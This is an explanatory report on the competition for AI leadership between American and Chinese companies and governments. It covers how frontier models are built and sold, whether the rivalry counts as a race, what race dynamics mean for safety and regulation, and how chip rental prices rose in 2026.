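# The race for AI leadership between countries and companies: what drives it and what it does to safety and regulation

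## The competitors, what they build and what they hope to win

The competition for leadership in artificial intelligence (AI) is a contest to build the most capable AI systems and gain the most from them. A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build these systems, and their governments treat the outcome as a matter of national power. Politicians and journalists usually call it a race. Critics fear that pressure to keep up with rivals leaves companies less time and money for safety and makes governments less willing to regulate. Whether they are right depends partly on how the business works and on what each competitor would count as winning.

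### Making and selling a frontier model

The competition centres on large language models, computer programs that read, write and converse in ordinary language. A model consists mainly of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine what text it produces from a given input. These numbers start out random. In training, the developer's computers run text through the model in small pieces (tokens, each a short word or part of a word), compare the model's prediction of the next token with the actual one, and adjust every parameter slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the model can continue almost any text. *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com editors, 2025) reports that GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and drew on 45 terabytes of data. After this initial training, developers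 train the model further, on human ratings of its answers and on problems with checkable solutions, until it works as an assistant or as an agent that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

Training requires compute, which means both the chips, data centres and electricity behind AI and the amount of calculation they perform. The chips are usually graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. Developers that own too few rent more by the GPU-hour, which is one hour's use of one chip. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token of training text. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3 × 10²³, operations. Later frontier models have used far more.

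Running a trained model to answer users is called inference, and it takes only about two operations per parameter per token. A thousand-token answer from GPT-3 therefore needed about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ operations, and the model had to give around 900 million such answers before inference had used as much compute as training. A service with hundreds of millions of users can pass that number within days. The developer pays for training before the first sale, so it loses heavily on a model that few people use. It also pays for inference with every answer, and a very popular model needs many chips long after its training has ended.

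More compute has so far produced better models in a fairly regular way. Researchers describe this pattern with scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, its training data and the compute used to train it. Many leaders of frontier companies expect the pattern to hold, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Anyone who shares that expectation has a reason to buy more chips than their rivals. Between training and release, developers can also use chips and staff to test a model for dangerous behaviour and correct what the tests find. A developer's safety investment is the compute, staff and time it devotes to this work, including any delay to the release.

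Developers offer their models in one of two ways. A closed model stays on computers that its developer controls, and customers use it through a subscription or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send text to the model for a fee based on volume. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares prices using the list price per million tokens, with separate rates for the text a customer sends and the text the model returns. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run.

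In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) calls an open-weight model "open source" only if its makers also release the training data and code, so that others can study or repeat the whole process. Some research groups do this, including the American institute Ai2. But Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found none that included the description of the training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

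When a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can earn money by hosting the model and charging for inference. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such company, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in the summer of 2026, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. The comparison leaves out OpenAI's own chatbot, ChatGPT, and sets summer against spring in a fast-growing market, but it still shows that use of open-weight models extends well beyond hobbyists. Publishing the weights also reduces the developer's control, because it can alter or withdraw a closed model at any time but cannot recall weights that others have already copied.

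### The companies and the states

| Company | Home | Main products in AI | How it offers its models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT models, ChatGPT | Closed at the frontier; released the open-weight gpt-oss in 2025 |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude models | Closed |
| Google | United States | Gemini models, its own AI chips | Closed at the frontier |
| Meta | United States | Llama and Muse models | Open-weight releases since 2023 |
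| xAI, part of Elon Musk's SpaceX | United States | Grok models | Closed at the frontier |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi models | Open-weight |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen models | Many open-weight releases |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek models | Open-weight |
| Huawei | China | Ascend AI chips, some models | Chiefly a chip supplier |
| Nvidia | United States | GPUs, Nemotron models | Chiefly a chip supplier |
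| TSMC | Taiwan | Manufacture of chips that others design | Makes no models of its own |

Other competitors include Amazon, which rents out data centres and now has a strong open-weight model, and the Chinese company Zhipu, which publishes the GLM models.

Some of these competitors also supply the others. Nvidia designs the GPUs that most developers depend on, and TSMC manufactures them. A government that wants to slow a foreign developer can therefore restrict what its suppliers sell. The United States does this through export controls, which limit foreign sales of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Huawei's chips matter to China largely because they give Chinese developers a domestic substitute.

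The United States and China are far ahead of other countries. Segal counts forty notable models from the United States in 2024, fifteen from China and three from Europe. He also reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance (the computing power of linked groups of AI chips) and China had 15 percent. Both sets of figures predate much of the recent data centre construction. Segal places a group of middle powers below the two leaders, including the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea. They hope to become strong in some part of the supply chain, such as energy or chips, so that they depend less on Washington and Beijing.

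Private companies do most of the work of building AI, unlike in nuclear physics and space exploration, where public money drove discovery. By Segal's account, the US government spent roughly $3.3 billion on AI research outside defence in the 2025 fiscal year. Private investment in American AI passed $109 billion in 2024, about thirty times as much, though that money pays for much besides research. Governments compete mostly by helping, restricting or buying from companies.

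Who leads in December 2026 depends on the measure, though the top competitors are fairly clear. Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any publicly available model, 368 on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis built to compare models over time. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, a score the best closed models had reached about three months earlier, and Amazon's Ergo led the American open-weight models with 323. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores sooner with models they keep private, so the true order may differ from the public ranking. In sales, Cloutier and colleagues call OpenAI and Anthropic a duopoly, although open-weight models had begun to challenge it.

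### A short chronology

- On 20 July 2017 China's State Council released a national AI plan, available in English in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), with the goal of making the country "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030.
- On 1 September 2017 the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, told students that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, according to Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*.
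- On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public, and its user numbers soon grew faster than those of any earlier technology product.
- In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, which made Chinese developers famous abroad even though, in the view of Cloutier and colleagues, nobody used it for economically valuable work.
- On 23 July 2025 the administration of President Donald Trump published an action plan for American supremacy in what Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, describes as a race with China.
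- On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced that the United States and China would hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents, as Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, relates.
- On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord on safety at the White House, which Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up as an agreement to police themselves.

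### Four things to win

Berkowitz notes that Trump has said the main thing that matters in AI is beating China, which leaves open what beating China would mean. Competitors pursue at least four aims: market share, national income, military and intelligence advantage, and being first to superintelligence. These aims differ in how much they leave for whoever comes second. The same data centre can serve all of them, so a large chip order is poor evidence of which aim the buyer is pursuing.

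Market share is the ordinary commercial aim, and companies state it most plainly to investors. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that by August 2026 Anthropic's sales were running at more than $65 billion a year. Basu reports that a leaked draft of the prospectus for its share offering laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion of new funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Such valuations make sense only if the leaders keep both their customers and their profit margins. Cloutier and colleagues describe the fear that if open-weight models stay close enough to the frontier at a fraction of the cost, models could become interchangeable and the leaders' margins would collapse.

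Governments speak more often of national income. In 2017, China's State Council set targets for the core AI industry to exceed 1 trillion RMB by 2030 and for related industries to exceed 10 trillion. In his foreword to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump expects breakthroughs to "spark entirely new industries". The middle powers have a similar aim, but theirs doesn't require leading in AI. Segal writes that they hope spreading AI through their economies will matter as much as inventing it, or more. By that reasoning, a country can gain a great deal from a model built elsewhere.

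Military and intelligence advantage is relative, because a weapon or a spying tool is worth more when the adversary has nothing as good. Both leading states have said they seek this advantage. In the same foreword, Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. China's 2017 plan includes strengthening national defence among its purposes and calls for civilian and military users to share technology with each other. Putin's remark also concerns this kind of advantage, although Russia has no company among the leading developers.

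The military aim is more awkward for companies, which supply the tools but don't always accept how they are used. Anthropic fell out with the US Department of Defense in late 2025 and early 2026 over AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk while, as Segal points out, Anthropic's Claude model was supporting American operations in Iran. A country's companies may therefore not want the same things from AI as its government.

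Superintelligence is AI that surpasses the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. It does not exist, and researchers disagree about whether and when it will. Segal writes that if scaling laws continue to hold, it could arrive within three to five years, and systems able to improve themselves rapidly could make the leaders permanently impossible to catch. That possibility makes being first look far more valuable than in a contest for customers. The competitors that state building superintelligence as a goal are mainly companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company was beginning to aim for it, and later that year Meta named its new AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs. But Anthropic warned investors in its leaked prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its technology, and Basu describes its chief executive, Dario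 Amodei, as the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development.

Governments are harder to place on this point. The strategic objectives in China's 2017 plan include world-leading theory, technology and industry, but not a machine that outthinks people. American statements have become difficult to interpret because Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September 2026 to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". In official American documents, the phrase now covers a customer-service chatbot as well as the hypothetical system. According to the White House, China had agreed to the new term at the summit a few days earlier. But *Urgent* (2026), the announcement of the same dialogue by China's state news agency, Xinhua, used "artificial intelligence" throughout.

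## Whether the competition is a race

The word "race" suits some of these four aims much better than others. A race is a competition in which being first is worth more than being second and each side moves faster because of the other. Four conditions have to hold for a competition to be a race in this sense.

| Condition | Evidence for it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The competitors share a goal | Both spend heavily on reaching the same thing | One wants superintelligence, the other wants AI in its factories |
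| Being first is worth more than being second | The winner can shut the loser out or extend its lead | The loser copies the result cheaply a few months later |
| Each knows the other's pace | Public releases, test scores, intelligence reports | One side guesses, and guesses wrong |
| Each moves faster because of the other | Plans change when the rival advances | Both would have moved just as fast alone |

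Believing that they are in a race is often enough to make companies act as if they are. A company that wrongly thinks second place is worthless will hurry as much as one that is right. The last condition is the hardest to check, because it concerns what a competitor would have done without its rival. It also matters a great deal for policy. An agreement to slow down could give all the companies something they want if they hurry only because of each other, but it would have to be forced on them if they would hurry anyway.

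American work on the atomic bomb met only some of these conditions. Scientists such as Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard pressed for the project because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. But according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022), Hitler decided against an all-out effort in June 1942, after his advisers estimated that a bomb would take three to four years. The Americans kept hurrying to beat a rival that had largely stopped, though they were probably right to, given what they knew in 1942. In 1944 the project took 0.4 percent of their national output.

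### Patent races, arms races and ordinary rivalry

In a patent race, companies look for the same invention, and one of them gets an exclusive right to it for a fixed period. The finish line is clear, and the losers may get nothing. Nobody can obtain such a right over a model's general abilities. Contributors to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, object to the race metaphor partly because AI competition has no finish line and rivals rapidly copy what the leader learns. One way to copy is distillation, training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one.

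In an arms race, two states build up their forces in response to each other. There is no finish line, and each side's strength matters relative to the other's. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, which have many uses, rather than to a missile or a submarine. On that view, states can have an arms race in one use of AI, such as autonomous weapons, without having one in AI as a whole. The phrase became common in a military context. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a 2015 open letter in which researchers warned that work on AI weapons could start a global arms race. In 2018 Michael Griffin, then an under secretary of defense, asked for more American investment in AI but said the country was not yet in such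 a race.

Commercial rivals watch each other and hurry, as racers do, but the company in second place usually still makes money. Two airlines can both profit from the same route, and a customer lost this year may come back next year. Much of the competition for AI subscribers is like this.

### The case that there is a race

American officials freely call the competition a race. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable people. The White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 action plan. At the plan's launch, Trump said America had started the AI race and was "going to win it", according to Axios' *AI's global race in the dark*.

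Company leaders talk the same way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI* that Altman and Amodei both say a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states. The day after Trump's second inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America "Must Win the AI War".

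By themselves, these statements are weak evidence, because most of the speakers want something from the government. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the online AI policy publication Transformer, gives an early example. In 2017, Altman told American intelligence officials that OpenAI needed billions in public money because China already had an "AGI Manhattan Project" under way. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. OpenAI's comments on the 2025 action plan mentioned China more than thirty times and tied every policy proposal to it.

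A more serious argument, which doesn't depend on anyone's sincerity, is that a small lead could become a large one once AI automates AI research. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of another when its models become able to do most of its research, and that they make the work ten times as fast. By the time the follower reaches the same point three months later, the leader has done research that would have taken thirty months at the old pace. The follower then speeds up too, so the leader is still three months ahead on the calendar, but the gap in ability is ten times as large. If every advance makes the next one faster, the gap grows further.

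Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe this possibility in detail, although they oppose racing. Inferring a race between countries from this possibility requires five premises, and different people hold them.

1. Present methods will reach AGI within a few years. Altman predicts this. So did Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* made the argument popular in Washington. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction.
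2. AI will take over AI research, and each gain will speed up the next. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research group Forethought, think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if developers keep scaling without an agreement to slow down. Rendall and colleagues add that coding agents already have a crucial role in AI engineering, which may be an early stage of the process.
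3. Followers cannot close the gap by copying or stealing. Segal's warning about a permanent lead rests on this. Others, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.
4. The leader can turn better AI into power that nobody can resist. Aschenbrenner thought so, and wrote that the free world's survival was at stake. By Transformer's account the idea also took hold among policymakers under President Joe Biden. The political scientist James Fearon doubts it, since a nuclear-armed rival could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.
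5. China is after the same thing and would carry on even if the United States stopped. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, observes that advocates of racing usually treat their other assumptions as background and discuss only the race itself.

Aschenbrenner's version of the last premise was weaker than it may sound. His warning that the Chinese Communist Party would "wake up" to AGI implies that it had not yet done so in 2024.

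Anyone who accepts all five premises has a reason to fear the race as well as to enter it. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that if superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage and states put survival first, then a state about to lose the race has a strong motive to attack. This undercuts the step from "there is a race" to "we must win it", but it doesn't show that nobody is racing, because a race can be under way even if it is a terrible idea.

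### The American companies

The leading American developers share commercial and technical goals. They sell similar products to the same customers, and several of them say they want to build AGI or superintelligence. They also know a good deal about how fast their rivals are moving, because they release models publicly, testing firms compare the models within days, and the companies recruit from the same small group of researchers. They are less certain about what their rivals have not released.

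It's harder to tell whether being first is worth much more than being second. It hasn't been in the market so far, where OpenAI and Anthropic have both grown enormously while the lead has passed between them. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said at an Axios event in 2025 that the winner would build "the AI rails for the world". That would be a large prize if customers became unable to leave. Many of the people running these companies also believe in a more extreme prize, which depends on the automation of research.

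The companies also seem to move faster because of each other. When Anthropic revised its safety policy, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it made little sense to keep unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Futures Garden's *The AI Race*. That comes close to admitting that the company's plans depend on its rivals' speed. The position of Amodei, its chief executive, also fits the definition of a race, because he supports slowing the whole field but won't slow down alone.

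Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who has studied the subject since 2017, reaches the same conclusion. He writes that the race to AGI "that exists is between predominantly US-headquartered companies", in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025).

### The American government

US policy has been less consistent than US rhetoric. Transformer reports that senior officials under Biden came to think that AGI might arrive soon and that the first country to have it would gain lasting dominance. They restricted China's access to advanced chips partly for that reason. At the end of the term, officials told Axios that they had calculated every move to keep China from getting there first. Their beliefs and actions come close to meeting all four conditions on the American side.

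The Trump administration speaks of a race more often but defines winning differently. David Sacks, while he was the White House's AI adviser, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack", so that other countries use American chips, software and standards. This goal gives the United States a reason to sell chips abroad, even to China. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes that soon after the administration promised in late July to win the race, national security experts attacked it for letting Nvidia resume sales of some chips to China. The administration later also allowed sales of the more powerful H200 under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

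A government would be unlikely to sell its opponent the means to catch up if it were convinced that a few months' lead would decide the century, but it might if it wanted customers. Sacks argued that Chinese AI on American chips was better than a push by China to make its own. The sales are therefore evidence against a race to superintelligence, but not much evidence either way about a race for market share. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* adds that American factions still fight over the strategy with each decision, and that neither country has decided what winning would mean.

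Washington also doesn't know very well how fast China is moving. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* observes that there are so many statistics that a careful selection can support almost any story about who is ahead. AI is harder to measure than missiles, which officials can count, because a model's measured abilities depend on the test and a country's strength depends on how it uses the model. Missy Cummings, an engineer cited by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warns that states can fake advances in AI fairly easily, and that other states may then spend heavily to match abilities that don't exist.

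### What China is trying to do

The most direct objection to the idea of a race between the two countries is that China's government is trying to do something else. Kyle Chan, a specialist on Chinese technology, made this case in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* and developed it in testimony to Congress in April 2026. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, says that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology to strengthen many industries, and that AGI is not their goal. The country's developers compete along several lines at once:

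- Efficiency. They look for ways to get more out of limited compute, for instance by designing models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token.
- Adoption. They publish open-weight models, which have become popular with developers from Japan to Africa and in Silicon Valley.
- Physical uses. They put AI into cars, drones and robots. One company, Unitree, says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.
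- Chips. The state wants a supply chain that American restrictions cannot cut.

Official documents mostly fit this picture. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive plan for the technology, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. The five-year plan published in March 2026 does mention general AI, but only to state that the country will explore its "development paths". In The Wire China in 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote that most influential policy advisers in China did not think AGI was imminent. The two also saw no sign of a national project to build it. Such a project would need an enormous concentration of chips, and Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise compute.

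These sources are not fully independent, because Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind the Transformer article, and Rendall and colleagues rely on his work for much of their account of China. Chan reaches a similar view separately, which gives that view some independent support.

The leaders of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have all declared AGI an ambition, and company plans could matter more than government documents, as they do in the United States. Those who doubt that China is racing towards AGI point out that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Researchers in China also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who heads a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, thinks it requires a body that can act in the physical world, and he doubts that larger language models will achieve it.

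Low spending may reflect the limits on Chinese companies rather than what they want, though. Chan attributes China's emphasis on efficiency partly to a shortage of chips and capital. If Chinese companies had more compute, some might well use it as OpenAI does. A government might also keep a military AGI programme secret, and Rendall and colleagues limit their claim to how China talks and behaves in public. But a secret programme would still need chips and electricity on a scale that is hard to hide.

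A third reply is that the goals differ but the contest is no less serious. A writer in American Affairs considers it beyond dispute that Beijing wants international leadership in AI, but thinks the Chinese measure success by how widely AI is spread and used, while Americans look at test scores and data centres. This seems right, and if it is, each government can believe it is winning because they define leadership differently.

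On chips, however, China does speed up in response to the United States. Chan describes a "Manhattan Project-like program" to make China largely self-sufficient in chips, and he says two waves of American restrictions accelerated it. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of China's AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese chips made up nearly 41 percent. Even this is an unusual kind of race, because China needs to become self-sufficient before American restrictions do serious damage, not before another country does.

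### Dependence between the two countries

Justin Sherman objects to the phrase "arms race" for two reasons in an essay for the think tank New America, which HSToday summarises. He argues that the phrase implies one country gains enormously and the other loses everything, when the American and Chinese AI sectors depend on each other. It also suggests that AI is a single technology, when the term covers several very different ones. Sherman accepts that competition matters, and he expects AI to strengthen economies and armies and to shape the world order.

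The claim about dependence now holds better for models and people than for chips. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire says that American regulations have separated the two countries' production of AI chips. Chinese companies now design their chips at home and no longer have TSMC make them. Nvidia's falling market share supports his claim. But Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, and American companies accuse Chinese ones of large-scale distillation. China trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers, by Segal's figures, and many of them go to the United States.

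Dependence of this kind reduces the extra value of being first, because a country whose companies can download the other's models, or learn from them, loses less by arriving second. The two countries can still compete hard, and the dependence can even give each of them a way to hurt the other.

### Slow adoption

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also question the value of being first. They expect AI to improve quickly and transform society, but they think the pace at which people and organisations change will limit its effects more than the pace of invention will. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but new drugs still have to go through clinical trials that take years. A country that gets the better model three months early gains little if its hospitals, companies and ministries need ten years to use it. A country that reorganises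 faster could gain more, even with a slightly worse model. An expert interviewed by Harvard Kennedy School says the end game for the two powers is the spread of AI through the economy, not AGI.

Believers in superintelligence reply that a sufficiently capable AI would get around these obstacles. A narrower and more persuasive reply is that slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent a widening lead in AI itself, because AI research happens inside a few companies that don't need permission from hospitals or regulators to use their own models. Some military uses, such as finding weaknesses in software, may also spread faster than medical ones.

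Kapoor and colleagues have begun to test that possibility. They gave AI agents open-ended research to do, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. From this and similar evidence, they infer a growing gap between open-ended tasks and tasks with answers that are easy to check, where AI has advanced rapidly. The experiment is useful but doesn't settle the matter, because agents that write poor papers can still save researchers months of programming. If AI speeds up research enough, a lead could widen even if people supply the ideas. Slow adoption is therefore a strong objection to describing the competition as a race for national income, but a much weaker objection to describing it as a race for superintelligence.

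### How talk of a race can start one

Two countries can end up racing because people believe they already are. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, separated the risks of the race narrative from those of an actual race. Either could tempt developers to cut corners on safety or raise the chance of conflict. They asked researchers to consider describing AI development in other ways that would encourage cooperation.

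Katzke and Futerman regard the contest for superintelligence as a trust dilemma, which helps show when such talk matters. Each state most prefers joint restraint but does not want to hold back alone. In an invented example, joint restraint is worth 3 to each state, racing alone 2, racing together 1 and holding back alone 0. If a state thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 3*p* to it on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Restraint is the better choice when *p* is greater than one half. A speech that lowers *p* from 0.6 to 0.4 therefore changes what a sensible government should do, even if nothing has changed in any laboratory.

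The result depends on how each side ranks the outcomes. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing alone would be the best outcome, worth, say, 4. Racing would then be worth 3*p* + 1, which is always more than the 3*p* from holding back, so each side would race whatever it believed about the other. Whether talk can start a race therefore depends on how much the leaders of both countries fear losing control of superintelligence compared with how much they want to have it alone.

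Critics of race talk most readily cite the historical case of the "missile gap". In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile and launched the first satellite, and a report to the American president warned that the United States was falling behind. By the end of the decade key experts believed that the Soviets had a large enough lead in these missiles for blackmail or a surprise attack. The Army and Navy disagreed, but advocates of more missiles sidelined them. In 1961 an intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at four missiles, all at a single site. The United States had about forty, a ratio that Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear adviser at the time, later described as "ten to one in our favor". By then the American build-up was well under way, and according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, it hastened the arrival of weapons that leave a president only minutes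 to decide.

The case clearly shows that a false belief can make one side hurry. It is less clear that American haste caused the Soviet build-up. The Soviet Union greatly expanded its missile force later in the 1960s, but the Cuban missile crisis had given it another reason to. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because better intelligence corrected the experts of the 1950s, who were wrong about a number, whereas the argument about China is over its intentions, which satellite images can't show.

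Ó hÉigeartaigh has since strengthened the charge, calling the story of a US–China race for global dominance largely "a fiction" that Western companies and officials promote, often to their own benefit. He warns that it could become self-fulfilling, and there are some signs of this. Samm Sacks, of New America, was in Shanghai when the White House published its action plan. A Chinese participant at a meeting there told the group that the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect, in which American restrictions lead to Chinese retaliation and then to harsher restrictions.

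Most of the known Chinese reaction, however, has been to American actions. Chan attributes China's drive for self-sufficiency to the chip restrictions rather than to speeches. Race talk helped to justify those restrictions, so it may have contributed indirectly. But if the American government stopped talking about a race and kept its chip policy, China would probably respond in much the same way.

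Kerry McInerney's *Yellow Techno-Peril* criticises the rhetoric on other grounds, drawing on Asian American studies to show that the arms race narrative is deeply racialised. The title alludes to the "yellow peril", an old Western image of Asian people as a collective threat, and McInerney links the narrative to the idea of a "clash of civilizations", in which cultures are bound to fight. Her criticism bears on how Americans judge the evidence of a race, though not on whether Chinese companies are trying to build AGI. People who already see a whole nation as hostile will need little proof that its government is racing and will be slow to believe any sign that it isn't.

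### A verdict for each pair

The leading American companies are in a race with each other. They share a goal, follow each other's progress closely and change their plans because of it. The extra value of being first is doubtful, and their sales so far don't demonstrate it. But enough of their leaders expect superintelligence to make being first enormously valuable that the companies race anyway.

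The competition between American and Chinese companies is closer to a chase than a race. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu say they want AGI, and they try to stay within months of the American frontier, which certainly makes them move faster. The American companies have less reason to worry about the Chinese ones, except that cheap open-weight models threaten their prices. That competition over prices is ordinary commercial rivalry, and both sides can do well out of it.

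The US and Chinese governments are strategic rivals, and in chips and military AI their rivalry has features of an arms race. The public evidence does not show them racing each other to superintelligence. Washington has pursued that goal intermittently and is now at least as interested in selling its technology, while Beijing has never made it a national target. If China decided to pool its compute in one national project, that would be a good reason to change this judgement.

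The case for calling the competition a race is weakest for American companies and the Chinese state, the pair these companies mention most in Washington. The rivals most likely to beat an American company to AGI are other American companies, though the companies warn that the Chinese government is about to do so.

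## What has become cheaper in AI and what has not

How long any of these competitors can keep a lead depends partly on how much rivals must spend to catch up. In 2026, the rent for the chips that run AI models went up, although the cost of getting a model to do a given task had fallen very fast. It was therefore misleading to say, as people often do, that the cost of catching up is collapsing because compute keeps getting cheaper. "The cost of AI" can mean any of four prices, and they have not moved together.

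| Price | What it measures | Recent direction |
|---|---|---|
| Price of calculation | What a buyer pays for a chip, relative to how much arithmetic it can do | Down, at a moderate pace |
| Rent of a GPU-hour | What a customer pays to use one chip for an hour | Sharply up in 2026 for the newest chips |
| Price of a given ability | The cost of reaching a fixed score on a fixed test | Down very fast |
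| Cost of training a frontier model | What a developer spends to make one of the best models of its time | Up, though developers rarely publish it |

### The price of calculation

The price of calculation is a chip's cost divided by the number of operations it can perform each second. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses Robi Rahman's estimate that this price falls by about 30 percent a year. At that rate, a dollar buys about 1.43 times (1 ÷ 0.7) as much calculation as it did a year earlier, and the price halves in roughly two years.

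Fast memory and fast links between chips can matter more to a buyer than operations per second. To write each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and developers spread a large model over several chips that constantly exchange data. Counting only operations therefore misses much of the improvement. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of the research group's findings, reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to calculate grew 2.6-fold.

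The 30 percent figure may also be out of date. Rahman published it in 2024, and memory's share of chip component costs rose from 52 percent early that year to 63 percent by the spring of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Servers account for only 60 percent of the total cost of owning a large data centre, so cheaper chips reduce that total by a smaller percentage.

### The rent of a GPU-hour

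In the long run, rents for AI chips have to cover what the chips cost. Latent Space's *$2 H100s*, an analysis of an earlier slump in rents, estimates that an owner spends at least $50,000 on each H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, before paying for electricity and cooling. Over five years of continuous use, that comes to $1.14 an hour. But chips stand idle some of the time and investors want a return, so an owner needed about $2.85 an hour to do better than the stock market. In the short run, rents depend much more on how many chips are available, and during a glut owners will accept almost anything above their running costs.

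In 2026, chips were scarce. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, most observers had expected only six months earlier that chip rental prices would keep falling steeply. By the time of the analysis, customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September 2026.

The rise was steepest for the B200, a newer Nvidia chip, according to the Ornn index, which the investor Tunguz quotes in *How Large is the AI Circle?*. The index tracks the spot market, where customers rent chips at short notice. List prices also rose. Nebius, a company that rents out compute, raised its rates for several Nvidia chips by 17 to 21 percent on 1 October, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. In late November, the B200's rental price rose another 4.7 percent in a week, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls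 5.7%* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Rent of a B200 per hour | Kind of price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | $2.31 | Spot index (Ornn) | Tunguz |
| Late April | $4.95 | Spot index (Ornn) | Tunguz |
| September | $7.15 | List price (Nebius) | TMTPost |
| 1 October | $8.50 | List price (Nebius) | TMTPost |
| 20 October | $8.77 | Spot index (Ornn) | Tunguz |
| 28 November | $9.52 | Implied rental price | EconoTimes |

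These figures come from different series, but they all move in the same direction. On the Ornn index, the rent rose 3.8-fold between early March and 20 October. It more than doubled in the first six weeks of that period, so the size of the "2026 rise" depends heavily on the starting month.

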